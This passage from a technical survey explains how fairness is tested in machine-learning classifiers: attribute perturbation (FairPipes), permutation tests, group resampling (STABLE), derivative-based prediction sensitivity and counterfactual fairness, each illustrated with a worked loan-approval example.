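Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024), in *FairPipes*, put several ways of disturbing the column into one tool. They took the idea from mutation testing, in which software engineers insert small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. FairPipes alters the test data instead, to imitate changes that a model might encounter after its release. It measures a trained model's accuracy, group gap and equal opportunity gap, alters the sensitive column, and measures all three again. It has four operators:

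1. Column shuffling selects a percentage of the records at random and shuffles the attribute among them.
2. The new value introducer gives a percentage of the records a value that did not previously occur, by default "null".
3. Column killing overwrites the whole column with the value in the first record.
4. Redistribution tries to make all the values of the attribute equally common.

Assigning a new value mainly shows what the software does with a value it was not written to handle. None of the three loan rules covers an applicant who belongs to neither group, so the result would depend on the programmer's chosen default. The result of column killing depends on which applicant comes first in the file. Under Rule 3, it would change 10 decisions if that applicant belonged to A and 20 if that applicant belonged to B.

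Molinier and colleagues tested seven types of model: decision trees, random forests, AdaBoost, XGBoost, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and multilayer perceptrons (simple neural networks). They trained each type once with the software's default settings and once with settings tuned to the data. They used census records, German credit records and a COMPAS data set, with 11 sensitive attributes in all, including sex, race, age and marital status. They repeated everything 50 times under each of seven perturbation settings, including 0 percent, which leaves the data unaltered, for a total of 53,900 runs.

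The support vector machines barely reacted to any operator, while decision trees and perceptrons reacted most. Tuning could reverse this pattern. Tuned decision trees were among the most stable models, and tuned support vector machines were more sensitive than the default ones. Molinier and colleagues suggest that tuning limits a tree's size, leaving room for only the most useful inputs. One tuned tree for the COMPAS data had only two levels of questions, so it could use at most three inputs. A sensitive attribute not among them cannot affect the outcome. They suggest that tuning gives support vector machines a more precise boundary, so small changes in the data can more easily move a point across it.

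The default support vector machines may have been stable simply because the data were not rescaled. With its usual settings, this type of model compares records by the distance between them, so columns with large numbers count for more. Molinier and colleagues did not preprocess the census or credit data, so an amount of money in the thousands could easily swamp a column that codes sex as 0 or 1. If so, rescaling the data could change the result.

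Shuffling had the least effect of the four operators, often producing no significant change in either gap. This may be partly because FairPipes shuffles at most half of the records, and many of those get their old value back. Shuffling half of the loan applicants would change only about 7 decisions under Rule 2 or Rule 3, compared with 30 in a flip test. A small change after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the attribute.

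### Which group does a person belong to after the shuffle?

After altering the column, a tester can compute a group gap from either the original groups or the new labels. Molinier and colleagues write that they evaluate the models on the "modified datasets", which suggests they used the new labels, but they do not specify. The table shows how much this choice matters for the loan rules, using the average gaps after shuffling the whole column.

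| | Gap before | Gap after, by original group | Gap after, by shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 40 points against B | 40 points against B | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 30 points against B | 30 points against A |
| Rule 3 | 60 points against B | 30 points against B | 30 points against B |

Rule 1 approves the same 60 people before and after the shuffle. The shuffled labels split the applicants into two random halves, each with an expected approval rate of 60 percent. A tester who used the shuffled labels would report that the gap had disappeared, although the decisions had not changed. Shuffling only half of the records, the most that FairPipes does, would reduce the measured gap to about 20 points.

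Shuffled labels, like the randomly assigned names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, have no connection with a person's other qualities, such as income, so an average gap between them must come from the model's use of the label. This gap correctly shows that Rule 1 ignores the group, Rule 2 disadvantages A and Rule 3 disadvantages B. But it is a mistake to treat the difference between this gap and the original one as a change in fairness.

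On the census data, with family role as the sensitive attribute, Molinier and colleagues found that the fairness measures improved for all but one model. If they computed the measures with the new labels, relabelling alone could have produced some of that improvement. The gaps for the support vector machines did not change, which is consistent with using the new labels only if those gaps were already close to zero, because shuffling would otherwise have shrunk them. Column killing leaves only one label, so the new labels would give no second group to compare.

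Datta and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by keeping people in their original groups when they measure an input's influence on a gap. Their formula gives the group an influence of 0 under Rule 1, −30 points under Rule 2 and 30 points under Rule 3. The negative number means that randomizing the group widened the gap, because Rule 2's bias against A had been offsetting the effect of A's higher incomes. Little and colleagues likewise store group membership separately from the input they shuffle.

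### Permutation tests

Statisticians also shuffle group labels to find out whether an observed gap could be due to chance. The tester shuffles the labels beside the model's existing decisions, without rerunning the model, and computes the gap between the shuffled groups. She repeats this thousands of times. If very few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) proposes such tests for checking models before release.

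Under Rule 1, the bank approves 40 of 50 applicants in A and 20 of 50 in B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a gap at least that large in either direction. If the bank had only ten applicants and approved 4 of 5 in A and 2 of 5 in B, the gap would still be 40 points, but 52 percent of shuffles would produce one at least as large. The gap would then not be good evidence that the rule favours either group.

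This test and shuffling a model's input can give opposite results. Rule 1's gap is far too large to be chance, but shuffling the group before running the rule changes none of its decisions. Shuffling Rule 2's input changes 15 decisions, but the test finds nothing because the rule has no gap. Applied to the equal opportunity gap instead, the test would clearly detect a disparity in Rule 2, which approves half of the creditworthy applicants in A and all of those in B.

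The simplest version of the test can raise too many false alarms. Shuffling simulates two groups that are alike in every respect, but the tester usually wants to know only whether they have the same average or error rate. Two groups can have the same average score even though scores vary much more in the smaller group. Shuffling then mixes the two sets of scores and underestimates how far the gap between the averages can differ from zero by chance. The usual remedy is to divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. In large samples, this brings the rate of false alarms close to the level the tester has chosen, such as 5 percent.

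## What does changing the mix of groups show?

A bank that opens a branch in another city can keep its lending rule, but its mix of applicants will be different. Taturyan and colleagues propose judging a rule by how much its overall approval rate depends on that mix. They call a model fair if its predictions stay stable when the proportions of the protected groups change.

Group resampling changes how much each person counts in the total, but not their group, income or prospects of repaying. (The redistribution operator in FairPipes also evens out the groups, but by giving people new labels.) If B makes up a share b of the data and the tester wants a share p, each member of B gets the weight p/b and each member of A gets (1 − p)/(1 − b). Half of the 100 loan applicants belong to B (b = 0.5), so to imitate a city where 75 percent do, the tester counts each member of B as 1.5 people and each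 member of A as half a person. She doesn't need to rerun the model, because nobody's decision changes.

### Why the largest change equals the group gap

Let r_A and r_B be the approval rates in the two groups.

1. In the reweighted population, a share p of applicants belongs to B and a share 1 − p belongs to A.
2. Everyone in a group gets the same weight, so the approval rates within the groups are still r_A and r_B.
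3. The overall approval rate is therefore R(p) = (1 − p) × r_A + p × r_B = r_A + p × (r_B − r_A).

This is a straight line in p, and its slope is the difference between the two approval rates. Changing the mix changes the overall rate by the slope times the change in p. The largest possible change comes from replacing a population made up entirely of A with one made up entirely of B, and it equals the group gap. The line is flat exactly when the gap is zero, so stability under this kind of resampling is equivalent to demographic parity.

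| | Overall approval rate | If 25% are in B | If 75% are in B | Largest possible change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.8 − 0.4p | 70% | 50% | 40 points | 0% |
| Rule 2 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 30% |
| Rule 3 | 0.8 − 0.6p | 65% | 35% | 60 points | 30% |

Changing the mix of groups strongly affects Rule 1's results, even though the rule doesn't use an applicant's group. When B's share grows, more applicants have low incomes, and the rule refuses them. Rule 2's results don't change at all, even though it refuses 20 creditworthy members of A because of their group. The flip test gives the opposite result for both rules.

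The equivalence also means that a tester can learn no more about a model from resampling than from the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Hardt and colleagues call such a measure oblivious, and it cannot distinguish a rule that uses the group from one that uses only income. Resampling does give the gap an interpretation. A gap of 40 points means that the bank's overall approval rate will fall by 4 points for every 10-point increase in B's share of the applicant pool, provided that nothing else about the two groups changes.

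### Resampling the people who merit approval

The same argument yields the equal opportunity gap if the tester changes the mix only among applicants who would repay. Let q be B's share of these people, and let t_A and t_B be the approval rates among the creditworthy members of each group. The approval rate among all creditworthy applicants is

T(q) = t_A + q × (t_B − t_A)

so the largest possible change is the equal opportunity gap. Rule 1 gives a constant 1, Rule 2 gives 0.5 + 0.5q and Rule 3 gives 1 − 0.5q. Rule 1 is now the only stable rule.

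When the tester resamples whole groups, each group keeps its repayment rate, 80 percent in A and 40 percent in B. Resampling only the people who would repay requires holding a different quantity fixed. Taturyan and colleagues keep the overall share of repayers fixed, at 60 percent in this example, and let the repayment rates within the groups change.

Suppose she wants B to make up half of the 60 repayers instead of a third. She weights the 20 repayers in B up to 30 and the 40 in A down to 30, and keeps the weights of the 40 non-repayers unchanged. The repayment rate becomes 30 out of 40 in A, or 75 percent, and 30 out of 60 in B, or 50 percent. If she kept the old rates of 80 and 40 percent, 100 applicants could include 60 repayers only if 50 came from each group, and B's share of the repayers would still be a third. She therefore holds fixed the incomes of repayers and of non-repayers within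 each group, which is a weaker condition than fixing the repayment rates.

### Small changes to one person

Individual fairness fits the same definition, but here the tester does change people's features. She may move each person x to a new position T(x), provided the distance d(x, T(x)) is at most ρ. The population under test is a single person, so the change in the model's predictions is the distance between its outputs for x and T(x). A model satisfies individual fairness with constant L if its outputs for any two people differ by at most L times the distance between them. Taturyan and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when, for every ρ, these moves never change the model's output by more than Lρ.

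If the outputs for any two people differ by at most L times the distance between them, then moving a person by at most ρ changes their output by at most Lρ. Conversely, for any two people x and x′, the move that turns x into x′ and leaves everyone else in place is permitted when ρ = d(x, x′). Stability therefore limits the difference between their outputs to L × d(x, x′).

The proof does not supply the distance d, so someone still has to choose it. If d depends on income, rules with a sharp cut-off do badly. For example, a lender with a minimum income of $30,000 approves someone who earns exactly that and rejects someone who earns $29,999.

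### Averaging over possible mixes

An all-A or all-B population may never occur, so Taturyan and colleagues also consider a version in which p is random and the score is the variance of the overall approval rate. Because the rate is a straight line in p,

variance of R(p) = (group gap)² × variance of p.

If every mix from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the variance of p is 1/12. The approval rate then has a standard deviation of about 11.5 points under Rule 1, zero under Rule 2 and 17.3 points under Rule 3. Limiting the variance of the approval rate is equivalent to limiting the gap.

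They then add the stricter requirement that the approval rate stay close to a chosen target. They measure this by the average squared distance from the target, which equals the variance plus the squared distance between the average approval rate and the target. In their experiments on demographic parity, the target is the average prediction of an ordinary model on the training data. Here, the accurate Rule 1 can serve as the ordinary model, which sets the target at 60 percent.

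| | Variance | Squared distance of the average from 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Rule 3 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Rule 1 now has the best score despite its 40-point gap, and Rule 2, which has no gap, ties with Rule 3. A very small total guarantees a small gap, but a large total can come entirely from missing the target. It is also unclear whether a lender should want a constant approval rate. In a city where 90 percent of applicants belonged to B, only 44 percent would repay, and a bank that still approved 60 percent would knowingly make bad loans.

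### The STABLE method

Taturyan and colleagues built a learning method, STABLE, on this stricter measure. It trains 30 logistic regressions, each on the training data reweighted to a different mix of groups, and predicts with a weighted average of them. To choose the weights, it estimates each model's approval rate at 60 mixes, then minimizes the models' average loss while keeping the squared distance from the target below a limit. This optimization problem is a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve.

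The method also includes two constant predictors in the average, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no, so that a solution always exists. In most settings it adds 20 regressions trained on data with some labels reversed. Without these regressions, STABLE could flatten the line on the census data only by relying on the constant predictors, and its accuracy fell sharply.

On the census and COMPAS data, the researchers simulated new populations by reweighting the test set. STABLE stayed closest to the target in every setting. On COMPAS, it balanced accuracy and the gap better than two standard fairness methods, but on the census data it lost more accuracy than they did to reach a small demographic parity gap. Reweighting leaves each group's internal make-up unchanged, so these simulations cannot show whether the approach would still work if the population really changed.

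A harder test used real differences between American states. The data come from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which built prediction tasks from a large annual census survey to replace the 1994 census data that most fairness papers use. The task is again to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Taturyan and colleagues trained on 80,000 people in California and tested on 11 other states, whose populations were 68 to 95 percent White. The table gives their results for demographic parity, with all the fairness methods set to tolerate a gap of about 1 percentage point.

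| Method | Accuracy | Average group gap | Distance from target in the worst state | Slope across states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Training with a fairness constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points | 14.6 points |
| Adjusting a trained model's outputs | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points | 21.7 points |
| Shifty, designed for changes in group mix | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points | 4.2 points |
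| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points | 6.7 points |

STABLE came closest to the target and was at least as accurate as the others. With equal opportunity as the goal, it again had the smallest worst-state distance, 3.0 points, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary model and 14.2 for constrained training. None of these models takes race as an input, so a flip test would have scored them all zero.

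The last column gives the slope of a line fitted through the 11 states, which is how much the average prediction would change between a population with no White residents and one with only White residents. If the theory described these states exactly, this slope would equal the group gap. But the ordinary model has a gap of 12.2 points and a slope of only 4.1, while the adjusted model has a gap of 4.0 points and a slope of 21.7. The slopes are rough estimates because they come from 11 states in a fairly narrow range, but the two columns differ even in how they rank the methods. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between states do not exactly follow their resampling rule.

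### When the groups themselves change

STABLE formally guarantees that, with enough data, the average prediction stays near the target for every mix of groups in the range used for training, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which mix the model will be used on. But the guarantee assumes that each group has the same distribution of features, and the same share of people who merit approval, as in the training data. White Californians and White residents of another state may have different jobs, ages and wages, and reweighting Californians can't reproduce those differences.

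Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens when only the share of people who merit approval changes within a group. If s is that share, the group's approval rate is

s × (approval rate among those who merit it) + (1 − s) × (approval rate among those who do not).

Suppose a recession lowers the repayment rate in group A from 80 to 60 percent, while the mix of high and medium incomes among A's repayers stays the same. Rule 2 approves half of A's repayers and nobody else in A, so its approval rate for A falls from 40 to 30 percent. Its approval rate for B stays at 40 percent. The rule has not changed, but its demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 10 points. Its equal opportunity gap is still 50 points, because that gap does not depend on how many people would repay.

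Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can keep demographic parity through such a change only by coincidence. For Rule 2 to keep it, A's repayment rate would have to change by exactly twice as much as B's. The equal opportunity gap stays the same under a weaker assumption, that repayers and non-repayers within each group keep the same features.

Even reweighting can fail when more than the mix of groups changes. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using cases from two US states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They compared how often the right condition was among the model's top three guesses for each age group. The largest difference between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data and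 12.86 on the Colombian data. Statistical tests showed that the two datasets differed in patients' ages, in how common some conditions were among patients of the same age and sex, and in how images of the same condition looked. Reweighting the American cases by age would have corrected only for the difference in ages.

The reliability of the assumption may depend on whether a developer uses the model where it was trained or somewhere new. Ding and colleagues found that training on one state and testing on another changed both accuracy and fairness measures unpredictably, in either direction. From 2014 to 2018, the fairness measures were more stable than accuracy.

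## Can sensitivity be measured without flipping the attribute?

A flip test is awkward for a continuous attribute such as age, because the tester has to decide which ages to compare, and comparing many of them takes many runs. Several measures instead use a derivative, which is how fast the model's score changes with a small change in the attribute from its actual value.

### The derivative and the flip

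Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, define the prediction sensitivity of a model F for a person x as

prediction sensitivity = |∂F(x)/∂a|

where a is the sensitive attribute. Developers of neural networks already compute derivatives to train them, and the same software can compute this one. The calculation needs neither an edited record nor the person's true outcome.

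Suppose a lender's model adds up each applicant's points, z, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Group membership is coded 0 or 1 with a coefficient of 1, so being in group 1 adds one point. The derivative of the score s with respect to group is the coefficient times s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for an applicant in group 0 with a score of 0.5. Flipping that applicant's group raises the score to 0.731, a change of 0.231. The two numbers are close because the logistic curve is nearly straight around 0.5, but they can differ a lot elsewhere on the curve.

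| Coefficient of group | Score in group 0 | Derivative | Actual change after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.493 |

A derivative of 1.25 is a rate per unit of the attribute, not a change in the score, which never exceeds 1. The derivative therefore depends on how the developer codes the groups. Coding them as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 would halve the derivative without changing any applicant's score. Maughan and Near warn against comparing sensitivities across models for a related reason. A value of 0.1 may be negligible in a model whose other inputs have derivatives of 10, but large in another.

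They tried the measure on a small neural network trained on the census data. The network predicted a high income, the favourable outcome, about half as often for women as for men. The gap was 4 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 4.5 percent for women and 8.5 percent for men. When they discarded every prediction whose sensitivity to gender exceeded a threshold, the group measures improved, and lower thresholds improved them more. This is weak evidence that the discarded predictions were the unfair ones. Derivatives tend to be small where a score is close to 0 or 1, so a low threshold keeps mainly the clear cases. In this model, most of those were probably low earners of both sexes.

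### Hard decisions and uneven scores

Derivatives fail for a rule that gives only a yes or a no. Rule 3 from the loan example can be written as a points system that gives two points for a high income, one for a medium income and one for belonging to group A, and approves anyone with more than 1.5 points. A tiny change in the group points moves nobody across the threshold, so the derivative of the decision is zero for all 100 applicants, even though changing the group flips the decision for 30 of them. Decision trees have the same problem, because their output stays constant until an input crosses a cut-off.

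A tester can avoid the zeros by using the score from before the threshold. If the bank feeds each applicant's points minus 1.5 into the logistic function, the results are as follows.

| Applicants | Derivative | Actual change in score | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 medium-income in A, 10 medium-income in B | 0.235 | 0.245 | Yes |
| 10 low-income in A, 10 high-income in B | 0.235 | 0.195 | No |
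| 20 high-income in A, 30 low-income in B | 0.149 | 0.195 | No |

The derivative is the same for the 30 people whose decisions change when the attribute is flipped and for 20 others whose decisions do not. It depends on how close a person's score is to the threshold, but not on whether flipping the attribute would move the score towards or away from it. A high-income member of B is already approved, and switching to A would only raise their score by a point.

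The tester also needs access to the model's internals, or at least to its scores. *MAFT* (2024), which tests models from the outside, estimates each derivative by changing one input by a small amount h, running the model again, and dividing the change in the output by h. With a 0/1 attribute and h equal to 1, this flips the attribute for someone in group 0. With a very small h, the estimate is zero for a model that reports only its decisions, except for the rare person exactly at a threshold.

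The derivative can mislead even when a model's score is continuous, if the score changes unevenly. Suppose the score is the logistic function of 10a − 5, where a is again 0 or 1. For a person with a = 0, the score is 0.007 and the derivative is only 0.066, but a flip raises the score to 0.993 because the curve is steep around a = 0.5. In a neural network with many inputs, the derivative may also jump when some other input changes slightly, so two nearly identical applicants can have very different sensitivities.

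Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, respond by smoothing. They make n copies of a person's record, add a little random noise to each, compute the derivative for every copy and keep the largest:

smooth prediction sensitivity = max over i = 1, …, n of |∂F(x + noise_i)/∂a|

They adapted this from SmoothGrad, which averages the derivatives to show which pixels matter to an image classifier. They took the maximum instead because they wanted the worst case near each person. The result depends on how much noise the tester adds, and taking more copies can raise the result but never lower it. With many inputs, the copies may still miss the steep regions.

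To test the measure, they trained an ordinary model and a fairness-trained one on the same data and labelled a prediction "unfair" if the two models disagreed. They call this a crude approximation, since nobody knows which individual predictions are truly unfair. On the census data, a simple network disagreed with its fairness-trained counterpart on 1,015 of 6,188 people. The "fair" and "unfair" predictions had different distributions of sensitivity on the census data, but the distributions looked fairly similar on COMPAS. Smoothing made little difference, which suggests these networks were already fairly smooth. Smooth sensitivity distinguished "fair" from "unfair" predictions with only modest accuracy.

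### Models that do not receive the attribute

If a model has no sex or race input, there is nothing to differentiate with respect to. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, therefore train a second model, A, to predict group membership from the other inputs. They then combine the derivatives of the two models:

prediction sensitivity = Σ |∂A(x)/∂x_i| × |∂F(x)/∂x_i|, summed over all inputs i

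An input adds a lot to the sensitivity only if it influences both the classifier's score and the prediction of the person's group. Suppose a lender uses income and a neighbourhood rating. For one applicant, the derivatives of the lender's score are 0.20 for income and 0.10 for neighbourhood, and the derivatives of the group model's prediction are 0.05 and 0.30. The sensitivity is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.04. Neighbourhood accounts for three quarters of it, although income has twice as much influence on the score.

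The measure therefore includes the effect of proxies, which a flip test leaves unchanged. It also needs group labels only to train the group model, not at prediction time. Maughan and colleagues suggest running it continuously beside a deployed classifier. The developer records the average sensitivity on test data, and an alarm goes off when a new prediction's sensitivity is much higher, so that an expert can decide the case instead. Outsiders such as journalists usually can't do this, because computing the derivatives requires full access to both models.

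However, the measure also counts legitimate inputs that correlate with the group. A smoothed version of Rule 1 ignores the group but would still have positive sensitivity, because income helps predict both group and approval. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge such false positives, but write that there will be no false negatives if the group model captures the correlations correctly and the derivatives are informative.

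The second condition can fail when the group model is very accurate. If a logistic model assigns someone a 99 percent probability of being in a group, its derivatives are about 25 times smaller than at 50 percent. The people whose other inputs reveal their group most clearly could then have the lowest sensitivities.

**Evidence from census and COMPAS data.** Maughan and colleagues trained one classifier on the original data and another on the same data plus a copy of every record with the sensitive attribute flipped and the outcome unchanged. They treated disagreements between the two classifiers as likely violations of counterfactual fairness, and tested whether these predictions had higher sensitivities than the rest. The table shows how often a randomly chosen disagreement had a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen agreement. Guessing would give 50 percent.

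| Data and attribute | After 10 rounds of training | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 59.3% | 69.9% |
| Census, race | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS, sex | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 78.0% | 75.1% |

These averages over 30 trials are better than guessing, but they may overstate how well the measure detects unfairness. Any two classifiers tend to disagree about borderline cases, where scores are near the threshold and derivatives are often large. Comparing two ordinary classifiers trained from different random starting points would show how much of the result comes from this. The averages may also understate how well the measure works, because flipping only the attribute leaves its proxies in the training data, so both classifiers may discriminate through a proxy and agree with each other. As Maughan and colleagues point out, a high sensitivity would then be correct and the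 label wrong.

### Accumulated prediction sensitivity

Text classifiers have no attribute column, and information about gender may be spread over many words. Krishna and colleagues, in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, generalize the derivative measure to this case. For a classifier that gives probabilities f_1, …, f_K for K classes, they define

P = wᵀJv = Σ_k Σ_i w_k × v_i × |∂f_k/∂x_i|

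J is the table of absolute derivatives, with one row per class and one column per input. The weights w set how much each class counts, and the weights v set how much each input counts. Each set of weights is non-negative and adds up to 1. For the logistic lender with a score of 0.5, the absolute derivative is 0.25 for both approval and refusal. If all of v is on the group input, P is 0.25, the same as the original measure.

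In text, the inputs are the numbers in each word's embedding, which represents the word inside the model. Krishna and colleagues weight all classes equally and choose v in two main ways. They either spread the weight over a fixed list of gendered words, or train a model to predict gender from the text and give more weight to words with larger derivatives in that model. In their examples, "she" and "her" received high weights, but so did "social" and "architecture", because those words helped to predict gender in the data. They scale the weights to add up to 1 so that a very confident gender model does not shrink the whole score.

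**Relation to demographic parity.** Krishna and colleagues give a proof that P is zero if v puts weight only on protected inputs and the model satisfies "statistical parity", another name for demographic parity. However, their proof instead assumes that changing the protected inputs while holding the others fixed never changes the output. A flip test checks this condition, and Rule 1 passes that test without satisfying demographic parity. A model that ignores the protected inputs is guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if its other inputs are statistically independent of the protected ones.

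In Krishna and colleagues' hiring example, a model scores applicants on years of education and hair length, and women's hair is about 8 units longer on average. Gender is not an input, so the score's derivative with respect to gender is zero. They recommend multiplying the derivative with respect to hair length by the average difference in hair length between women and men, which gives a positive P. For an applicant with a score of 0.5, this product is about 2, but the score can rise by at most 0.5.

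**Relation to individual fairness.** Suppose a classifier satisfies individual fairness with constant L. If two records differ only by t in input i, no class probability can differ by more than Lt. Dividing by t and letting t shrink towards zero shows that every derivative is at most L, so P, which is a weighted average of derivatives, is also at most L.

This argument assumes a standard mathematical distance between the raw inputs, which may not be a good measure of how similar two people are. It also works in only one direction, because a low P does not establish individual fairness. The model's output may still change sharply with inputs that have little weight, or at some distance from the person being tested.

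### The comparison with human judgements

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the measure agrees with people's sense of bias. They used two data sets: Bias in Bios, where a classifier predicts one of 28 occupations from a short biography, and Jigsaw Toxicity, where it predicts whether an online comment is toxic. From each they took 900 texts that the classifier had misclassified, because they expected more biased predictions among the mistakes. At least three crowd workers judged whether each prediction looked biased, and the majority decided. Agreement among the workers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 for the biographies and 0.47 for the comments, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

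The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with these judgements. The comparison measure is a word-swap test, which makes replacements such as "he" for "she" and records the change in the predicted probabilities.

| Measure | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Word-swap test | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Derivatives, listed gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
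| Derivatives, listed gendered words and embedding values | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| Derivatives, weights from the gender model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| Derivatives, weights from the gender model and embedding values | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The best version did better than the word-swap test on both data sets, but even a correlation of 0.441 accounts for only about 19 percent of the variation in the judgements. The gain came mostly from the weights, since the correlations were barely higher than the swap test's when the derivatives covered only listed gendered words. A swap test that also changed words such as "volleyball", which aren't explicitly gendered but may be associated with women, might have narrowed the difference.

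The workers' judgements measure whether a prediction looks stereotyped, which is slightly different from whether it depends on gender. Their instructions included, as an example of bias, a biography of Mary, an experienced data analyst whom the classifier labelled a nurse. A worker can recognize the stereotype but cannot tell whether the classifier would have given a man with the same biography the same label.

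A poor gender model can remove the advantage. When Krishna and colleagues halved the number of female examples used to train it, the correlation for biographies fell to 0.259, below that of the swap test. They recommend using the list of gendered words when no good gender model is available.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2022 study used an older type of neural network to classify the biographies. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested derivative measures on newer language models that detect hate speech. They compared the derivatives for words naming a race, gender or religion with the change in the model's probability when they replaced those words with the names of other groups.

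Among 4,000 predictions about race by the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger derivatives and 0.09 points in the other half. This is good evidence that, within one model, derivatives can help find the predictions most sensitive to a swap. A much larger language model that classified the predictions directly separated them less well, with average changes of 4.42 points for those it labeled biased and 2.35 for the rest.

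Derivatives were much less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared versions of each model with different training or prompts, and no derivative measure consistently ranked them as well as a swap test on a small validation set. This fits Maughan and Near's earlier warning about comparing sensitivities across models. The swap test also often required less computation.

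Researchers now also use derivatives during training. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) applies them to medical image classifiers. It calculates each internal feature's contribution to the score by multiplying the feature's value by the derivative of the score with respect to that feature. One feature may raise the scores of one group of patients while another lowers them by the same amount, leaving no gap in the output. The method therefore penalizes differences between groups in the contributions as well as in the scores.

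Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, developed a training method for continuous attributes such as age. For discrete attributes, they recommend comparing actual values. On COMPAS, they measured the average derivative and the average effect of a flip on the model's score before its conversion to a probability. In the ordinary model, the two were similar, at 0.32 and 0.29 for race. One version of their training reduced the derivative to 0.02 but the effect of a flip only to 0.08. For sex, the corresponding figures were 0.01 and 0.11. A developer who trained the model this way and then checked it with derivatives would underestimate the remaining effect of a flip. Two versions that put more relative weight on removing the attribute's influence reduced both quantities to about zero.

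Reducing the derivative to zero can also change how a model uses its other inputs. In a simulation by Edström and colleagues, the true outcome depended on a protected attribute with a coefficient of −1 and on two correlated inputs with coefficients of 1. Penalizing only the derivative for the protected attribute brought its coefficient to zero, but the other two coefficients fell to about 0.5 because the model used those inputs to recover part of the attribute's effect. Edström and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the influence of legitimate inputs close to their influence in the ordinary model.

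## How do these measures differ from counterfactual fairness?

When a tester flips the sex on a woman's loan application, the edited record describes a man with the same income, job and credit history. But if employers pay women less than men, she would probably have had a higher income as a man. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group and had everything affected by membership, such as income, changed too. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from individual fairness if a tester ignored the connections between a person's features.

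### The definition and the three steps

Nobody can observe what a person's record would have been in another group, so the tester has to calculate it. Kusner and colleagues use a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how causes and unobserved factors produce each variable. The observed variables are the sensitive attribute A and the person's other features X. U stands for background factors, such as talent or luck, that none of the observed variables cause. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute a and features x,

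P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, and the subscript A←a′ means that the tester sets the attribute to a′ and recalculates whatever depends on it. Both sides start from the same person's real record. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the person's background factors from their real record.
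2. Action: set the attribute to its new value.
3. Prediction: keep the background factors from the first step, recalculate everything downstream of the attribute, and run the model on the result.

A flip test omits the first step and the recalculation, so it isolates the model's direct use of the attribute. Counterfactual fairness also covers effects that reach the decision through income, education or anything else the attribute influences.

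A perturbation test can pass a model that counterfactual fairness rejects and fail one that it accepts. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them, although it never uses race. An insurer that also uses race can correct for this. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A price based on X − A depends only on aggressiveness, so it is counterfactually fair. Changing A while holding X fixed changes this price but not one based on colour alone.

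A model is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. Race and sex influence so many features that there may be few such variables. Kusner and colleagues therefore also estimate the background factors and predict from them.

### The loan applicants in the other group

To apply the definition to the 100 loan applicants, we need a causal model. Suppose group membership shifts a person's income but leaves their rank within the group unchanged. The 15th-richest applicant in A, who has a high income, would also rank 15th in B but have a medium income. The table gives each rule's decision for a person as a member of A and then as a member of B.

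| Rank in group | Income in A, in B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | high, high | approved, approved | approved, approved | approved, approved |
| 11–20 | high, medium | approved, approved | approved, approved | approved, refused |
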